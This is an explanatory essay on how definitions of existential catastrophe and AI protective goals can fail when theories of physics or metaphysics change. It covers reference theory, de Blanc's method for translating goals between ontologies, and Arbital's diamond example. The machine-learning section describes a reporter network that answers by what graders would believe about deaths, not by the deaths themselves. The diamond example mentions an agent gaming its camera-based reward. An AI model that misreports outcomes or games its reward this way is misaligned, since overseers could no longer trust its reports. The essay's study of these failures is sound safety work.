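# Defining existential catastrophe so that the definition survives changes of physical or metaphysical theory

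## What is an existential catastrophe, and how can a new theory upset its definition?

An existential catastrophe is the premature extinction of humanity or its successors, or a comparably large and lasting loss of the value of their future. An existential risk is a chance of such an event. Nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI are the causes that researchers discuss most. Researchers have argued over the exact definition since the early 2000s. It is hard to settle partly because any definition has to use words such as "human", "death", "possible" or "experience", whose meanings depend on some account of what the world contains.

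Philosophers call such an account an ontology. It lists the things and properties that exist according to a theory or an agent's model of the world. A nineteenth-century chemist's ontology included atoms, understood as small solid bodies. In quantum field theory, the basic items are fields that extend through all of space, and the chemist's atom is a pattern in them. Replacing one ontology with another is called an ontological revision.

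Most revisions of a theory don't affect daily life, since bread feeds people whichever theory is true. But they can matter a good deal to a person, institution or AI system with a protective goal, meaning an instruction to prevent existential catastrophe. The words of the instruction refer to things that exist according to the old theory. After a revision, whoever holds the goal has to work out what those words now refer to, if anything.

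### The main definitions

The simplest proposal defines existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) refines this to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The extinction must be premature, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only when the universe reaches a state in which nothing can live (its "heat death"). The definition doesn't mention the human species because *Homo sapiens* could slowly evolve into a new species, and that alone would be no cause for concern. It refers to life that originated on Earth because a thriving settlement on another planet would make up for an empty Earth, but the survival of unrelated aliens would not.

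Defining existential catastrophe as extinction leaves out futures that seem about as bad. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth, prevents all rebellion by mass surveillance and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. An extinction definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, although surely the regime did most of the damage. Greaves adds the examples of a nuclear war that permanently leaves a small population at subsistence level, and climate change that permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can feed.

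To cover these cases, one can define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value by what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition judges events by how things actually turn out, so nobody can be certain at the time whether a takeover qualifies. It also counts some odd cases as catastrophes. Helping a stranger across the road changes who meets whom and which children are born, and could lead to a permanent dictatorship a century later. Greaves does not think this defeats the definition, because it doesn't imply anything about how much to spend on preventing such acts. But it gives her a reason to prefer a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

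Cotton-Barratt and Ord had proposed an expected-value definition because of a regime from which humanity has a slight chance of escape. If a catastrophe must be permanent, then a later escape would mean, strangely, that the takeover had never been one. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe, and if the last chance of escape later disappears, that is another. Greaves's version is a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

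E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

V assigns a value to each possible world, p gives the probabilities that a given evaluator's evidence supports at a given time, and E[V, p] is the expected value under those probabilities. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the expected value of humanity's future, and α is the fraction of it that must be lost for an event to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests 90%, and thinks 50% would also be reasonable. The terms p_C and p_X are the probabilities after counterfactual imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the event does not happen to the worlds that would have resulted if it had. Ordinary conditioning, the usual way to update on news, would count mere evidence of a catastrophe, such as the discovery that a dictatorship is permanent, as a catastrophe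 itself.

Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation now and 0 after extinction, and α is 0.9. A dictatorship then takes over. There is a 99% chance that it lasts and the future is worth 2, and a 1% chance that humanity escapes and the future is worth 100 again. The expected value is now 1.98 + 1, or about 3. The loss of about 97 exceeds the threshold of 90, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe even though humanity might escape.

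Greaves's preferred wording also requires the loss to be permanent. This is meant to exclude cases such as a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all and dies without lasting effect on anyone else. The expected loss could equal that of extinction, but the misery would be brief, unlike the losses that worry people in practice.

Most of the literature speaks of "potential" instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Toby Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". People could disagree about what potential is. Torres (2015) points out in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* that a transhumanist, who hopes technology will take people beyond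 their present biology, might measure it by growth and computing power, while an anarcho-primitivist might say that humanity fulfils its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. Greaves thinks that, on the best reading, "potential" just means expected value. She considers measuring it by how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible policy, but rejects this, since many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes precisely because people would not follow that policy.

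All of these definitions except extinction are evaluative, meaning that you have to know what is good to apply them. A purely descriptive definition would avoid that. The chapter *Democratising Risk* argues for a descriptive definition on the political ground that defining existential risk by loss of value ties the whole field to one group's values. Greaves is less convinced, and notes that the only purely descriptive definitions so far are the extinction ones, which are too narrow.

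Evaluative and descriptive definitions both depend on a theory of what the world contains, though the dependence is easier to see in descriptive ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord let "value" stand for whatever we care about, so the word does not name any particular physical or biological thing. But an agent that applies their formula needs an actual function V, which takes descriptions of worlds as input, and those descriptions must be written in some ontology. Greaves observes that people usually arrive at descriptive definitions by replacing evaluative words with a description of the cases they believe to be important. Such definitions therefore depend on the factual beliefs people held when they wrote them.

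### How a change of theory breaks a definition

Sometimes a term has no counterpart in the new theory. In their defence of longtermism (roughly, the view that effects on the far future should weigh most in our decisions), Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill ask what people with that outlook would have done in the Middle Ages. They might well have backed the spread of Christianity, perhaps by violence. Greaves and MacAskill use the example to discuss considerations that nobody has thought of yet, but it applies equally well to changes in ontology. Suppose a medieval benefactor regards the damnation of most souls as the worst thing that could happen, and leaves a fortune with the instruction to save as many souls as possible. If a new theory does not include immortal souls, the word "souls" in that instruction has no counterpart in it.

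The instruction now concerns something that does not exist. If the trustees record zero souls saved for every action, all actions tie, and founding a hospital scores the same as burning down a village. If they leave the number undefined, they cannot rank actions. Sensible trustees would switch to something similar, such as people's lives or their suffering, but the written instruction gives them no basis for doing so or for choosing a substitute. The AI researcher Peter de Blanc, writing in 2011 about artificial agents, called this kind of problem an ontological crisis. The word "person" could fail in the same way, even if it seems much safer than "soul", because the benefactor would have thought "soul" was safe too.

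A term can also have more than one counterpart in a new theory, as "human" does. As long as *Homo sapiens* was the only intelligent, sentient life of its kind on Earth, and people thought species were fixed, nobody had to decide whether "the survival of humanity" meant the survival of the species or of intelligence and sentience. Evolutionary theory separated the two meanings because it implies that "every state is an in-between state", as Torres puts it, and that no species is a final form.

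Torres describes two scenarios in which the readings lead to different conclusions. In the first, natural selection turns humans into a wiser and kinder species over millions of years. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so this is an existential catastrophe under a definition that names the species, even though the outcome seems good. In the second, engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies itself, and the copies make themselves far more intelligent than any human. They kill everyone, settle the cosmos and live happily from then on. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived, and its potential, as a transhumanist would measure it, is intact. By Bostrom's wording, no existential catastrophe has occurred, even though every human being has been killed.

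Torres suggests repairing the definition by specifying the group at risk as the present population, or any future population that we care about. This gives the right answer in both stories, but it depends mostly on what "care about" means, and people have no settled attitude to kinds of being that their ontology has never included. Greaves's reading of humanity as intelligent, sentient life doesn't fully settle the matter either. She grants that a takeover by AI without any sentience need not be an existential catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with very good lives. The choice of reading has large practical consequences, since someone trying to protect the species would try to stop a replacement that someone trying to protect intelligence and sentience might help bring about.

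The failure that is hardest to notice occurs when a new theory makes a definition give absurd verdicts, though every term in it still has a clear meaning. Ord has considered identifying humanity's potential with the value of the best future that remains possible. On this reading, potential can fall but never rise, and an existential catastrophe is a steep fall. Greaves points out that under quantum theory there is always some minute chance that matter will fluctuate into a different arrangement, including one that restores an extinct humanity "down to the last atom". The best possible future is then the same after extinction as before. Potential has not fallen, so an agent using this definition would not count human extinction, or any other event, as an existential catastrophe.

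Greaves argues that counting only realistic possibilities would bring probabilities into the definition, since the difference between a realistic possibility and a bare one has to depend on how probable it is, and that one may as well then use expected value. That seems right. The best-possible-future reading also has the same defect without any exotic physics, because the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape leaves the best possible future unchanged.

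Some older cosmologies also undermine the idea of a permanent loss. According to an essay in Salon (2023), Xenophanes, Empedocles and the Stoics thought that humanity was bound to disappear and return, over and over, so extinction was inevitable but never irreversible. Thomas Moynihan, writing for the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, describes a long-lived assumption that if humans died out, they or something of equal worth would eventually re-emerge, because the cosmos was by nature as full of moral worth as possible. He credits the earth sciences with helping to change this view. On the older view, extinction was an interruption, so the clause in Bostrom's definition about permanent destruction of potential could never have applied to it.

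Thermodynamics upset the definition of existential catastrophe as extinction. Given the heat death of the universe, every possible future ends in extinction, so the definition needs the word "premature". If later physics ruled out heat death, that word would also become a problem, because extinction at any date would count as premature.

Quantum fluctuations pose little problem for the expected-value formula, since a minute probability adds almost nothing to an average unless the value at stake is correspondingly vast. But new physics could upset the formula by changing the bracket on the right-hand side, the expected loss from immediate extinction. If physicists came to accept something like the Stoic cosmology, the loss from extinction would be only the loss from the interruption. The threshold, which is a fraction of that loss, would fall with it, and quite ordinary misfortunes could pass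 it. If the bracket were exactly zero, any event with the slightest expected loss would be an existential catastrophe. If it were negative, because the world would be better off without humanity, an event that changed nothing would qualify (zero is greater than a negative number) and extinction itself would not. Greaves notes that a definition that uses extinction as its benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. She has in mind ethical disputes about merely possible people, suffering and animals, but a discovery in cosmology could also make that condition fail. In an endless universe, if the expected values on both sides of a subtraction are infinite, the difference is undefined.

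### Why the question is pressing for AI systems

When a theory of what exists changes, human institutions usually cope by improvising. Trustees who stop believing in souls still have compassion, habits and neighbours who would object to burning villages. An AI system that pursues a written objective may have fewer safeguards. Systems that learn from human writing probably absorb much of the same common sense, but nobody can test how they would apply it under a theory that does not exist yet.

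Such a system may also reach the new theory before its makers do. They could not then have told it how to translate its protective goal, still stated in the old vocabulary, into the new theory, and they might be unable to check the translation. If a term had no counterpart, the system could at least report an error. If "human" had two counterparts, the system might choose one without reporting the choice. If every term still referred to something, as "possible" does in the quantum case, no check of the vocabulary would reveal that anything had gone wrong.

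## Do words like "death" keep their meaning when a theory is replaced?

Chemists kept the concept of water when they found out what water was made of, but they abandoned phlogiston, the substance that earlier chemists thought escaped from burning things. The medieval benefactor's "soul" was abandoned too, and anyone who writes a protective goal would like to know whether "death" and "human" would also be abandoned. Philosophers have argued for decades about what connects a word to its referent, the thing it names, and their answers lead to different predictions about this.

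### Descriptions and samples

On the descriptive view, a word refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it, and to nothing if nothing fits. This gives the right result for "phlogiston" and for "miasma", the bad air that doctors once blamed for epidemics. Applied strictly, though, the view implies that far too many words refer to nothing. Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, quotes the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's remark that a fixed position was part of what "earth" meant to the people who called Copernicus mad. On the strict view, their word "earth" did not refer to our planet, because the planet moves.

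Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed the main alternative, the causal view. In *Meaning and Reference*, Putnam (1973) imagines a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth could have had exactly the same thoughts about "water" as his double on Twin Earth. Putnam holds that their words still named different things. When people on Earth point at a glass and call what's in it water, they mean that liquid and anything that is the same liquid, even if it may take centuries of science to find out what counts as the same. "Water" therefore named H2O even before hydrogen was discovered.

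This is encouraging for "death", because there are billions of samples to point to. Someone who wrote "prevent deaths" in 1750 could have meant whatever had happened to the people buried in the churchyard, even if his theory of physiology was wrong. He didn't need to be an expert either. Putnam says he can't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still refers to elms because he relies on other speakers who can tell them apart.

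But a sample fixes what a word refers to only if there is also some respect in which other things must match it. For water, this is chemical composition, while for death it could be the loss of heart function, brain function or experience. The causal view also has trouble explaining how a word can ever fail to refer, and Hao, in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*, reports the complaint that it makes reference too easy. If the benefactor had pointed at people talking and used "soul" for whatever in them does the thinking, he would have been referring to brains, and his trustees would now have to save brains from damnation. Hao's own theory combines the causal and descriptivist views by using descriptions of what a thing causes.

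For existential catastrophe the difficulty is more basic, since there has never been one to point at.

### Words that split

Some words neither clearly survive a change of theory nor turn out to be empty, and "mass" is the standard example. In Newton's mechanics, an object's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and its mass doesn't depend on its speed. In Einstein's theory, no single quantity has both properties. Proper mass, m, stays the same at every speed, but multiplying it by velocity gives the wrong momentum. Relativistic mass, m/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c the speed of light, gives the right momentum but grows with speed. At 87% of the speed of light, it is twice the proper mass. For an airliner, the two differ by less than one part in a trillion.

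In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), Hartry Field asked which of the two quantities Newton meant by "mass". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that there is no fact of the matter, and that the word partially refers to both. Some philosophers disagree, and hold that "mass" referred to proper mass from the start. If Field is right, much of what Newtonians said about cannonballs is still true, because it is true on either reading. The ambiguity caused no trouble until physicists began to study very fast objects, just as the ambiguity of "human" caused none until people imagined successors to *Homo sapiens*.

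Kuhn's *Dubbing and Redubbing* describes how students learn "force", "mass" and "weight" as a set, along with Newton's laws. The second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, both describes how bodies move and teaches the student what "mass" means. A change in the meaning of one word therefore usually changes the meanings of related words. Two successive theories may have no common language into which both translate completely, which is what Kuhn meant by calling them incommensurable. He criticises the causal view on the grounds that scientists occasionally rename whole sets of things at once, and that a name keeps a fixed referent only between those episodes.

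A person can understand a theory that is incommensurable with their own. A historian can learn that the word translated as "motion" in Aristotle covers every change with two end points, not just change of place. Even after becoming bilingual in this way, the historian may be unable to translate Aristotle's sentences into modern physics. Similarly, an AI system could understand the old wording of its protective goal but have no sentence in its new theory that means the same. It would then have to choose what to preserve. Kuhn compares such choices to those of a literary translator, which often have no simply right answer.

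To judge whether "death" is that fragile, Norton suggests looking at how crowded its possible referents are. If coins weigh about 5 grams each and a bag of them weighs 51 grams, the bag holds ten coins, because there is no such thing as 10.2 coins. The possible answers are sparse, so a small error does no harm. Mathematical functions are dense by comparison, so a slight change to a definition picks out a different function. Near zero, for example, y = x and y = sin x are almost the same, but they are different functions.

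At present "death" seems to have few borderline cases, because people rarely spend long between being alive and being dead. A new theory of matter wouldn't add any, but uploading minds to computers would, and so would replacing a brain's neurons one by one with electronics. Theories and technologies that introduce things very like death are probably a greater threat to the word's meaning than new physics.

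Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes a test that could help us judge in advance which terms in physics will keep their meaning when a theory is replaced. The test is whether we can specify what a term refers to within the range of conditions where the theory is accurate. "Death" probably passes for human bodies in familiar conditions, but this gives little guidance about uploads, which are outside that range.

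### Defining death by its role

A definition can also describe what death does and leave open what it is. The philosopher David Lewis set out a general method for this in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) and illustrated it with a detective story in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972). A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, and so on. The detective's listeners have never heard of X, Y or Z, but they now know what each of them did. If the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. This identification follows from the story and the facts, so nobody has to decide to make it.

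To treat "death" in the same way, begin with what everybody knows about it, as Lewis proposed to do for pain and other mental states. A short list might be:

- A person who goes long enough without air, food or water undergoes death.
- Afterwards the person never again thinks, feels or acts.
- The body cools and decays.
- People mourn a death and go to great lengths to put one off.

Next, join these into one long sentence and replace "death" with a variable: a person who goes long enough without air, food or water undergoes x, afterwards the person never again thinks, and so on. Call the result T[x]. The definition is then

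death = the one and only x such that T[x]

The remaining words, such as "person", "thinks" and "decays", keep the meanings they already had. The last step is to look through the best current theory for something that fits the list. A physiologist might find that the permanent shutdown of the brain fits. If physicists later replace particles with quantum fields, the new theory will describe the shutdown as a change in a pattern of fields. The shutdown will still fit, since nothing on the list mentions particles. The agent can therefore deduce what "death" names in the new theory without anyone supplying a translation.

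Suppose the people who wrote the definition were vitalists, who believed that a special force keeps bodies alive, and had added to the list that death is the departure of this force. Nothing fits the longer list, so on Lewis's strict rule "death" would name nothing, and an agent instructed to minimise deaths would have nothing to minimise. Lewis allows for such mistakes. A term should name whatever comes nearest to filling the role, provided that it comes near enough and nothing else comes equally near. If the detective's story is right except that Y went to the attic at 11:37 rather than 11:17, "Y" still names the culprit. The shutdown of the brain easily meets both conditions, so "death" still names it. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, grants that nothing seems to settle which assumptions belong in a definition of this sort, but argues that this seldom matters, because the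 imprecision doesn't normally leave the term's reference open.

The mistake would matter if it were in the important clause. On a theory in which everyone who dies goes on thinking and feeling somewhere beyond the reach of the living, nothing ends a person's thoughts for good. The end of the body fits the other clauses, so it may be the nearest thing to death, but the clause it fails is arguably the reason anyone wanted to prevent deaths. If the four clauses count equally, "death" still refers to the end of the body. If the failed clause outweighs the other three, nothing fits well enough, and an agent would record no deaths after a war that killed everybody. Lewis says that a near fit is "hard to analyze, but easy to understand". An intuitive understanding may be enough for the guests in his country-house example, but anyone writing an objective for an agent has to assign weights to the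 clauses.

Two things can also fill the role equally well. So far, the end of the living body and the final loss of a person's memories and character have coincided closely enough that either could count as death. But suppose engineers scan a brain, destroying it in the process, and run a copy on a computer. The living body would be gone, but the memories and character would continue in the copy.

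Lewis changed his mind about such ties. In 1970 he held that a term names nothing if two things fit its definition perfectly. On that view, the invention of the scanner would leave "death" without a referent, and the instruction would no longer cover even ordinary murders. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) he accepts that such a term refers equally to both, and cites Field's example of "mass". The later view is much better for a protective goal. A plague that kills everyone and leaves no copies causes death on both readings, so the goal still rules it out, though it gives no clear instruction about the scanner.

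The clause that a dead person never thinks again doesn't break the tie, because whether it is true of the scanned man depends on whether the copy is him, and so on the meaning of "person". Lewis's method takes the meaning of such background words as given. That is reasonable when a new theory changes one part of science, but much less so when it changes what we take people to be.

The natural repair is to make "person" a variable too and define it together with "death", as the detective introduced three names at once. A role definition of "existential catastrophe" would need to define even more terms together. Its claims might include that a catastrophe kills everyone or ruins nearly all of what they could have hoped for, that humanity has little prospect of recovering from it, and that a nuclear war could cause one. "Kills", "humanity" and "recovering" may all need defining too. As more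 words become variables, fewer words with settled meanings remain to fix what the definition refers to.

### Putnam's objection

Putnam's model-theoretic argument concerns the limiting case, in which every word is a variable and the only requirement is that the whole theory be true. He argues that this requirement is far too easy to satisfy. A consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects, with classes and relations defined on them, that makes all the theory's sentences true. If the world contains enough things, one can pair them with the objects in the model and copy the model's classes and relations onto them, which makes the theory true of the world almost regardless of what the world is like.

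For example, suppose a disaster has killed everyone, and a theory contains three sentences: every human is alive, no stone is alive, and nothing alive is dead. If "alive" refers to living things and human corpses, and "dead" refers to all dead things except human corpses, then all three sentences are true. An agent free to interpret its words this way could report that humanity was doing well.

The obvious answer is to add a requirement, for instance that "alive" must have the right causal connection to living things. Putnam replies that this is just more theory, because it adds a sentence that a suitable reading of "causal connection" will also make true. Lewis thinks this misreads the requirement, which is that the interpretation actually has the causal connection, not that a sentence about causal connections comes out true. Lewis's logic seems right to me, but it leaves open which requirement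 determines what "alive" refers to.

Lewis himself proposes that some things are better suited to be referents than others. Most classes are arbitrary, but a few reflect real similarities in nature. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, and metal things a more natural one than green things. The best interpretation of a theory balances making the theory true against choosing natural referents. The class of living things plus human corpses is too unnatural to be a good referent for "alive", so "every human is alive" is false after the disaster, as it should be.

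Naturalness excludes the wildest readings but helps much less in choosing between close ones. Lewis concedes that a rabbit's undetached parts seem only a little less eligible than the rabbit, if at all. The end of a body and the end of a mind's memories both seem to be eligible referents for "death", so naturalness probably won't settle the case of the scanner. Williams (2005), in *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, argues that the proposal has severe limitations even as an answer to Putnam.

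Lewis's account of natural properties faces a further problem when physics changes, because an agent then has to revise its estimate of what is natural. For Lewis, the most natural properties are the fundamental physical ones, such as mass and charge, which he leaves physicists to discover. Other properties are more natural the shorter the chain of definitions connecting them to these. Lewis could answer that the true ranking never changed, but the agent can only act on its estimate. Researchers studying natural latents, which are roughly quantities that different models of the same data should share, are looking for a test of naturalness that depends less on fundamental physics.

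### The same problem in training AI systems

Putnam's argument has a practical counterpart in machine learning. Suppose engineers have a network that predicts what will happen to a town under various plans. They train a second network, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal states and answer questions in English, such as "Will anyone die?" People grade the answers in cases where they believe they know the truth, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match theirs.

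The graded answers are analogous to Putnam's theory, and the predictor's internal states to the world. Training searches for some assignment of words to states that makes the answers true. The engineers want "die" to correspond to the states that represent deaths, but it could instead correspond to the states that represent what an observer would believe about deaths. The two assignments give the same answers whenever the graders can tell who has died, but differ when a plan would kill people without anyone noticing. A larger predictor probably contains more states that could accidentally take the place of the intended ones.

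Extra graded answers are what Putnam called "just more theory". They eliminate many odd assignments, but not the one that tracks the graders' beliefs, because it agrees with every answer they give. Engineers can penalise complicated reporters, which resembles Lewis's preference for natural referents. But if the predictor already contains a good model of people, this penalty may favour the wrong reporter, since consulting that model could be simpler than translating the predictor's other internal states. A more promising approach is to study the predictor itself, tracing what its internal states do and how they arose during training. Facts about the network then constrain the assignment, much as Lewis wanted the world to constrain reference.

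Large language models learn the word "death" from human writing, and on the causal view this could be enough for their use of the word to refer to death. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use arguments from Kripke and Putnam to dispute the claim that a model's words can't refer because its inputs are only strings of symbols. Critics answer that a word's history doesn't generally settle what it refers to. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a system could use "death" correctly in conversation while the internal quantity that guides its actions corresponds to something other than death.

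## Can a goal be translated into a new model of the world?

If a quantity inside an agent's model guides its actions, carrying that quantity over to a new model directly may be safer than relying on the meanings of words. Programmers could define the goal in a model they understand and give the agent a rule for converting that goal whenever the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) presents such a rule and applies it to a small example.

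### De Blanc's method

De Blanc assumes that the goal is a utility function, U, which assigns a number to each state of the old ontology, O₀. The agent now believes that a new ontology, O₁, describes its surroundings better. It can't apply U to the new states, because U only takes old states as input. De Blanc's solution is a translation map, φ (the Greek letter phi), which assigns to each new state a probability distribution over old states. The new utility function is U composed with φ, written U∘φ. For a new state s, it is an average over the old states o:

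(U∘φ)(s) = Σₒ φ(o | s) × U(o)

If a new state has a 70% chance of corresponding to an old state worth 10, and a 30% chance of corresponding to one worth 0, the new state is worth 7. The map runs from new states to old ones because the agent needs a value for every new state. De Blanc suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could write the utility function U for one ontology and have it translated automatically into all the others the agent might adopt.

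He sets three requirements for φ:

- It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling their states makes no difference.
- If the models are isomorphic (the same apart from the labels), φ should match each state with its twin.
- If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly do so.

In practice the last requirement matters most. De Blanc reasons that two good models of the same reality should both resemble it, and therefore resemble each other.

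His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent takes an action, the model moves to a hidden state that depends (perhaps with some randomness) on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the new state. For each action x, a matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A matrix A holds the probabilities of the observations in each state.

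To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map from old states to new ones, which he calls φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. With both maps, each model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, one can translate the present state into the old model, work out the effect there, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model does by itself. De Blanc chooses the two maps together so as to minimise the total error:

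Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, and matrix products read from right to left. The first half of the formula measures how badly the old model simulates the new one and predicts its observations. The second half measures the same in the other direction. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an approximate probability distribution q is from a true one p. It equals Σ p log(p/q), which is zero if the two are identical and infinite if q rules out something that p allows. De Blanc sums it over all the states.

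### A corridor with an extra cell

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays in place if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so its utility function U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for the others. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc thinks the agent should clearly still go to the right end or, less plausibly, to the cell before it, since the corridor is longer than expected.

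His program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, a procedure called hill climbing. The best result of ten runs was this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 for new cell 5 and 0 everywhere else, so the agent walks to the right end, as it should.

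The models fit each other less well than this suggests. Translating an old cell into the new model and back returns the original cell at least 85% of the time. But translating the middle cell of the new corridor into the old model and back returns the same cell only 28% of the time, and nearly always returns one of its neighbours otherwise. Predictions made through the old model are also poor in places. A step to the right from new cell 2 leads to cell 3, but the prediction gives cell 3 a probability of only 28% and cell 4 a probability of 72%. The goal survived because it concerned an end of the corridor, where the fit is almost perfect.

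De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only finite models of this kind, and the agent's sensors and possible actions have to stay the same. He leaves open how to handle continuous models or models with different time steps, and says the computation is intractable for large ontologies. Even for the corridor, the search found several local optima, meaning maps that no small change would improve but that weren't the best. An agent with a realistic model could easily settle on one of these and pursue a worse translation of its goal.

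### What prediction leaves open

The corridor is an easy test because the agent can see the right end, and each model has exactly one cell from which it can do so. Suppose the goal had been to stand in old cell 3. The same map then gives new cell 4 a value of 1 and new cell 3 a value of 0.496, so the agent would go to cell 4. This is correct if the programmers wanted the agent next to the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end. Both descriptions picked out the same cell in the four-cell corridor, and the two models' predictions contain no information about which one the programmers meant.

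Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, varies the example in another way, replacing the corridor with a four-by-four grid in which the agent can still only move left and right. The agent can reach the right side from any row. But if the top row has a fifth cell, an agent in the row below can never reach the rightmost cell of the grid. Pärnpuu says it isn't obvious what the agent would do. It would depend on whether "the right end" had meant the end of the agent's own row or the furthest point to the right, which nobody needed to decide when there was only one row.

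The method can go wrong even when the models fit perfectly. Suppose the medieval benefactor who left a fortune to save souls believed that only baptism saves a soul. His model has two states for each person, "baptised and saved" and "unbaptised and unsaved". A new theory without souls has the states "baptised" and "unbaptised". Both models predict the same parish registers, and in both a baptism moves a person from one state to the other. They are therefore isomorphic, and by de Blanc's second requirement φ has to match "baptised" with "baptised and saved". An agent using the method would go on baptising people as before. Trustees who no longer believed in souls would see little point in that, since the benefactor only wanted baptisms for what he thought they achieved. The quantity that de Blanc minimises doesn't reflect this, because it contains transitions and observations but no utilities.

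*Implications of automated ontology identification* raises the question of where a system would get information about people's values if it needs to understand those values to translate their concepts, but engineers have given it only people's answers to factual questions. Perhaps the information could come from assumptions that the engineers built into the learning method. Those assumptions would then partly determine what the goal becomes, and the engineers may not have chosen them with that in mind.

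Readers of de Blanc's paper have raised two further objections. One is that U∘φ can be too coarse. For example, a ship's autopilot might use a chart divided into one-kilometre squares and earn a point for each square between the ship and a reef. If a new chart has hundred-metre squares, and φ assigns each small square to the large one that contains it, the autopilot can move the ship 900 metres further from the reef and earn nothing, then earn a whole point for the next hundred. It would be more sensible to award a tenth of a point per small square. De Blanc's maps assign probabilities, so they can produce gradual changes in the score, but these changes are not guaranteed to be the right ones.

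Many new utility functions agree with the old one on average. To choose between them, an agent needs preferences about preferences, for example that similar states should have similar values. It also needs such preferences for things its old model never contained. If an agent is cautious about risking money and then discovers a new resource, its old utility function doesn't determine how cautious it should be about risking that resource.

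The other objection is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ, since the evidence for a new theory usually comes with an account of how it relates to the old one. Relativity, for example, includes formulas that reduce to Newton's at low speeds. Using such an account when it exists is surely better than searching for a map from random starting points. But a machine-learning system can acquire a model that predicts well without learning how its parts relate to older concepts. And the agent could not have learned from a formula relating two theories of physics whether the programmers meant "next to the right end" or "two steps from the left".

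### Making diamonds

One might hope to avoid these troubles by choosing a goal that physics can define exactly. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on a reference site started by AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, considers an agent whose only goal is to make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms, each bound to four others, so the programmers only need a utility function that counts such atoms.

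They face two difficulties all the same. They may not know what the world is ultimately made of, and so what a carbon atom is. And even if they know, they may be unable to find the carbon atoms in the agent's model. If the model is an arbitrary program that predicts what the agent's camera will show, there is no general rule for reading the number of diamonds out of it. (Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would only encourage it to put pictures in front of the camera.)

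In the first case, suppose that programmers around 1900 build the agent and let it consider only universes made of indivisible atoms. Their utility function can count diamonds in any universe it considers. Later, the agent sees experimental results from nuclear and quantum physics. None of its hypotheses includes nuclei, so the simplest one that fits may be that a gigantic computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating a quantum world and feeding the results to the agent's camera. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation. Arbital's article says it isn't obvious what behaviour this would lead to.

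Letting the agent believe in quantum physics wouldn't help if its utility function still assigned every quantum universe a value of zero. The agent would be almost certain that it lived in such a universe, but nothing it did there would affect its utility, so its choices would depend entirely on the tiny remaining probability that carbon atoms are fundamental. An agent meant to protect people could fail in the same way. If its utility function assigned value only to people made of indivisible atoms, it could know that a plague was killing everyone and attach no importance to it.

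The common-sense response is to decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons. But carbon-12 nuclei also have six neutrons, while carbon-14 nuclei have eight. The two form the same chemical bonds, but carbon-14 is heavier and radioactive, and the original goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of it counts. Arbital's article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who has learned that minds depend on brains made of many parts has to decide how much to care about a being with only some of those parts. So translating a goal can involve a judgement about what is valuable, even if all the facts are known.

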